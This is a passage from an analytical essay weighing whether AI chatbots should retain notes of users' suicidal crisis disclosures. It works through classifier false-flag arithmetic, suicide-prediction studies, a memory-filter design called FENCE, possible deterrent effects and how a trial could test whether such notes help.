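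With that reservation, the case is strongest for a note that lasts several days. It covers the time when the danger per day is highest, and it would still be there on Thursday. After 30 days, the state it describes would almost certainly be over, but she may still be more vulnerable than most people, which can justify asking how she is when she requests something ambiguous. After a year, ChatGPT would still be treating her differently because of one night, and the note would help much less per day. If she is in danger again by then, she may well say so, and a new disclosure is far better evidence than an old one.

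None of this research covers case D, in which a man threatens a colleague. Such a threat can stay dangerous for as long as the grudge lasts. Poddar's threat stayed dangerous for the two months he waited for Tatiana Tarasoff to return.

### How often a flag is wrong

A company has to find crisis disclosures before it can keep notes about them, and its classifier will make mistakes. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At that rate, a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users would have 1.8 million who show these signs and 1,198 million who don't.

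A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% catches 90% of real disclosures, or 1.62 million of the 1.8 million. If its specificity is 99%, it correctly leaves alone 99% of the other 1,198 million people and wrongly flags the remaining 1%, which is about 12 million. Only about 12% of the people it flags have made a real disclosure.

The assumed error rates are illustrative, since companies don't publish theirs. The table shows what happens when they change.

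| Sensitivity | Specificity | Weekly users who disclose | Flagged rightly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 99% | 0.15% | 1.62 million | 12.0 million | 12% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.15% | 1.78 million | 12.0 million | 13% |
| 90% | 99% | 0.075% | 0.81 million | 12.0 million | 6% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.15% | 1.62 million | 1.2 million | 57% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 0.15% | 1.08 million | 1.2 million | 47% |
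| 94.4% | 94.4% | 0.15% | 1.70 million | 67.1 million | 2.5% |

Catching more of the real disclosures barely changes the result, because almost all the errors are false flags on the large number of people who are fine. A company can improve specificity by flagging only the most explicit messages, but it then misses more people in crisis, as in the fifth row.

The last row uses error rates from a real test of a different task. In *What should AI forget*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to decide which of 15 kinds of sensitive information each of 1,300 messages contained. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, identified 94.4% of the kinds that were present, and its published scores imply that it also correctly ruled out 94.4% of those that were absent. About one decision in ten should have been positive, and two-thirds of the model's positive decisions were correct. If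 only 0.15% of users had made a disclosure, the same error rates would make 2.5% of its flags correct. A classifier built to spot explicit suicidal intent should do much better, because intent is easier to recognise than a category such as "adverse life event", on which even the researchers disagreed.

These error rates are per person per week, which makes them harder to achieve than the same rates per message. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages and a user sent 50 messages a week, she would have about a 40% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors were independent. In practice, errors cluster among certain users. A crime novelist, a nurse who writes up case notes and a father worried about his son might each be flagged every week.

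### Why the same error matters more to the police than to the chatbot

In the first row of the table, a provider that acts on every flag reaches 7.4 people who made no disclosure for each person who did. Acting does more good than harm only if it helps each person who made a disclosure more than 7.4 times as much as it hurts each person who didn't.

A kinder reply easily passes that test. Twelve million people a week would get a question they didn't need, but most would answer it in a few words or ignore it. Some would find it tiresome, especially someone like a novelist who gets it every week. A police visit clearly fails the test, because an officer at the door can frighten, injure or expose someone who was writing a short story, and does not reliably help a person who is suicidal.

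Human review could remove many of the errors before anyone outside the company hears about them. But reviewing 13.6 million flags a week, at five minutes each, would take about 28,000 full-time reviewers. If specificity were 99.9%, about 6,000 would be enough. Either way, strangers would be reading millions of private conversations that contained no crisis.

Keeping notes is somewhere in between, and the harm grows with the retention period. If the 12 million wrongly flagged people were different every week, a company that kept notes for 30 days would hold about 51 million mistaken notes at any time, and one that kept them for a year would hold more than 600 million. The real numbers would be lower because the same people set off the classifier repeatedly, but each extra week still adds wrong notes, while the correct ones become less useful.

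### Detecting words is easier than predicting a death

A correct flag means only that the person wrote something explicit. It is much harder to predict whether she will attempt suicide, and even health services with far better data than a chatbot company cannot do it well.

Kessler, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, studied 391,018 psychiatric admissions of American veterans. They trained a model on diagnoses, prescriptions, past suicide attempts, housing problems and local unemployment, and tested it on patients left out of the training data. If the hospitals had given intensive support to the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk, they would have reached between 22% and 32% of those who later died by suicide, depending on the period. Over 12 months, 1.2% of the patients in that top group died by suicide.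 If the model's prediction is read as a prediction of death, the rest were false alarms, although many of them probably needed the support anyway.

The model's predictions were also less accurate over longer periods. It ranked a patient who died above one who didn't about 80% of the time over periods of up to six months, and 74% of the time over a year. Records of earlier suicidal behaviour contributed about 15% of its performance, compared with about half from psychiatric diagnoses and treatment. A chatbot note is closest to a record of earlier suicidal behaviour, and a company would usually have little information about a user's diagnoses or treatment.

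Kessler and colleagues mention an earlier study of American soldiers in which more than half of the suicides after hospital discharge occurred among the 10% of soldiers at highest predicted risk. The soldiers' records were much more extensive, so a company could reasonably argue that keeping everything would improve its predictions too. But the army's advantage came from administrative and medical records that were already fairly complete, while old chats are patchy and contain only what users felt like typing. A company that collected enough to match the army would know as much about its users as an employer and a hospital combined.

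Berge and colleagues found in Swedish data that the usual risk markers did not show who would die soonest, so they suggested timely follow-up for all discharged patients instead of selecting some by recorded risk. A chatbot could similarly ask everyone who had disclosed a crisis that week how they were, without ranking them. It would then need to keep only the fact that a disclosure had happened, and only briefly.

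### What people want a chatbot to forget

Xu and colleagues also asked users what they had told an AI and later wanted it to forget. Their survey, the first of its kind, collected 179 incidents from 146 American adults. The researchers sorted these into 15 categories, which they later used to test the language models. A crisis disclosure could fall into three of them: "emotionally vulnerable disclosure", which covers despair, shame and loneliness; health, which includes serious mental health problems; and negative self-image.

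Some participants had disclosed more than they meant to while distressed, drunk or short of sleep. That describes the woman in case B quite well, and it supports her right to take the words back at least as much as it supports a delay. Others said they had needed to share the details to get any help. Many didn't trust deletion even when they used it, and wondered whether the information was "truly gone" or had become part of a permanent file.

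The survey can't show how common such wishes are, because the researchers recruited only people who had already wanted an AI to forget something. They also didn't ask participants whether they would have objected to a separate safety note.

The researchers then built FENCE, a filter between the conversation and the AI's memory. Users choose in advance which of the 15 kinds of information to protect, and all are on by default. When a message falls into a protected category, the assistant can still use it in the current conversation, but nothing from that conversation enters memory. The chat itself also disappears after 24 hours by default, though users can extend that to three days or a week, or keep the chat.

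Fifteen people each tried FENCE and an ordinary memory system on the same invented problem, adapted from their own experience. They found FENCE easier to understand (median score 4.5 versus 3.5) and trusted it more (4 versus 3), but it did not significantly reduce the effort of managing memory. Because the study had few participants, a one-hour session and made-up disclosures, it suggests only that the design is promising.

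With the ordinary system, only three of the 15 people found the page for managing saved memories. Seven asked the AI to forget, and two deleted the conversation. A company that accepts a deletion request only when it is made through the correct menus would therefore miss what most of these people were trying to do.

If the woman in case A had used FENCE on Monday, the chatbot would have had no memory of that chat on Thursday. Extending the timer to three days would not have changed that, since the filter blocks memory immediately and the timer controls only how long the chat remains visible. One participant compared some emotional disclosures to diary entries, and was fine sharing them in the moment but did not want the AI to bring them up later. A chatbot that respected this wish would write the cat advertisement without asking the woman anything.

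FENCE doesn't address what the company keeps. Xu and colleagues explicitly exclude model training, staff access and breaches of the company's servers. A safety summary stored apart from memory would also be outside FENCE's scope, so FENCE could work perfectly while the company still held the summary. Several participants worried about what the company retained, and an interface label reading "kept out of the AI's memory" might reassure them more than it should.

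### Would people say less?

The greatest potential harm from keeping crisis signals is that people will stop disclosing them. People who hide suicidal thoughts from their therapists often do so because they fear what will happen if they reveal them, but nobody appears to have measured how many chatbot users hold back because a record is kept.

Present behaviour is a poor guide, because many users don't know the rules. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of the recruitment material to avoid attracting only people who already worried about it. Participants wrongly believed that laws such as HIPAA protected their chats as they would a conversation with a licensed therapist. They also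 tended to treat a chatbot's apparent empathy as a sign that it was accountable as a person is.

If these people speak freely because they think the law protects them, their openness doesn't show that they would accept a company keeping a record. Some might say much less once they understood their legal position. Others might still accept a short note if it were protected as well as a therapist's notes. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed too few people to estimate how many users would react either way.

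The participants also considered emotional disclosures less worth protecting than their bank details or location. The researchers call this "intangible vulnerability". People who think this way probably won't look for a safety setting before a crisis.

The FENCE test offers slight evidence in the other direction. One participant said that knowing protected information would stay out of memory made the system feel "much safer", and another became more willing to keep using it. Telling users that the system will remember such information could therefore make them less comfortable, but 15 people's impressions of an invented scenario don't show how large that effect would be.

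Even a small deterrent effect could cancel the benefit of keeping notes. Suppose that 5% of people who disclose a crisis return within the retention period with a request that the chatbot can understand only if it knows about the earlier message, and that a good reply then helps them as much as a good reply to the disclosure itself. Keeping notes would increase the good the chatbot does by 5%. If one person in 21 kept quiet because of the notes, that gain would disappear. The percentage who return might be 1% or 20%, and some of those who avoided the chatbot would talk to a friend instead, which could be better for them. A company could at least measure and publish how many people return with such requests.

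### What would show that a note helps

OpenAI's tests did not isolate the effect of the notes, and outside researchers do not seem to have published a test of whether a disclosure from days earlier improves a chatbot's response to an ambiguous request, such as one for help rehoming a cat. A useful test would include the few users who are in danger and the many who are giving up a cat because they are moving, and would count how often the chatbot needlessly raised concerns with the second group. Without that group, a chatbot that treated every user as at risk would score well.

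Better replies would still not prove that fewer people came to harm. The nearest evidence is about follow-up by human professionals. Berge and colleagues cite an American study in which adolescents who received care within seven days of leaving a psychiatric hospital had a 56% lower risk of suicide afterwards. Teenagers who get to an appointment may have more supportive families than those who don't, so the appointment may not explain the whole difference. A chatbot asking how someone has been is also a much weaker intervention than a clinic visit.

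A randomised trial could settle the question in principle. Volunteers would agree to take part while well, and researchers would randomly decide whether to keep a short note on each of them. Even if participants were as much at risk as newly discharged patients, the trial would need about 125,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in suicides over three months. A large provider has enough users in crisis for that, but to find out which participants had died, it would need their names and a link to official death records for months after the notes had expired. Researchers could instead run a smaller trial and ask participants whether they had sought help, whether they had welcomed the follow-up and whether they had held anything back because they knew about the note.
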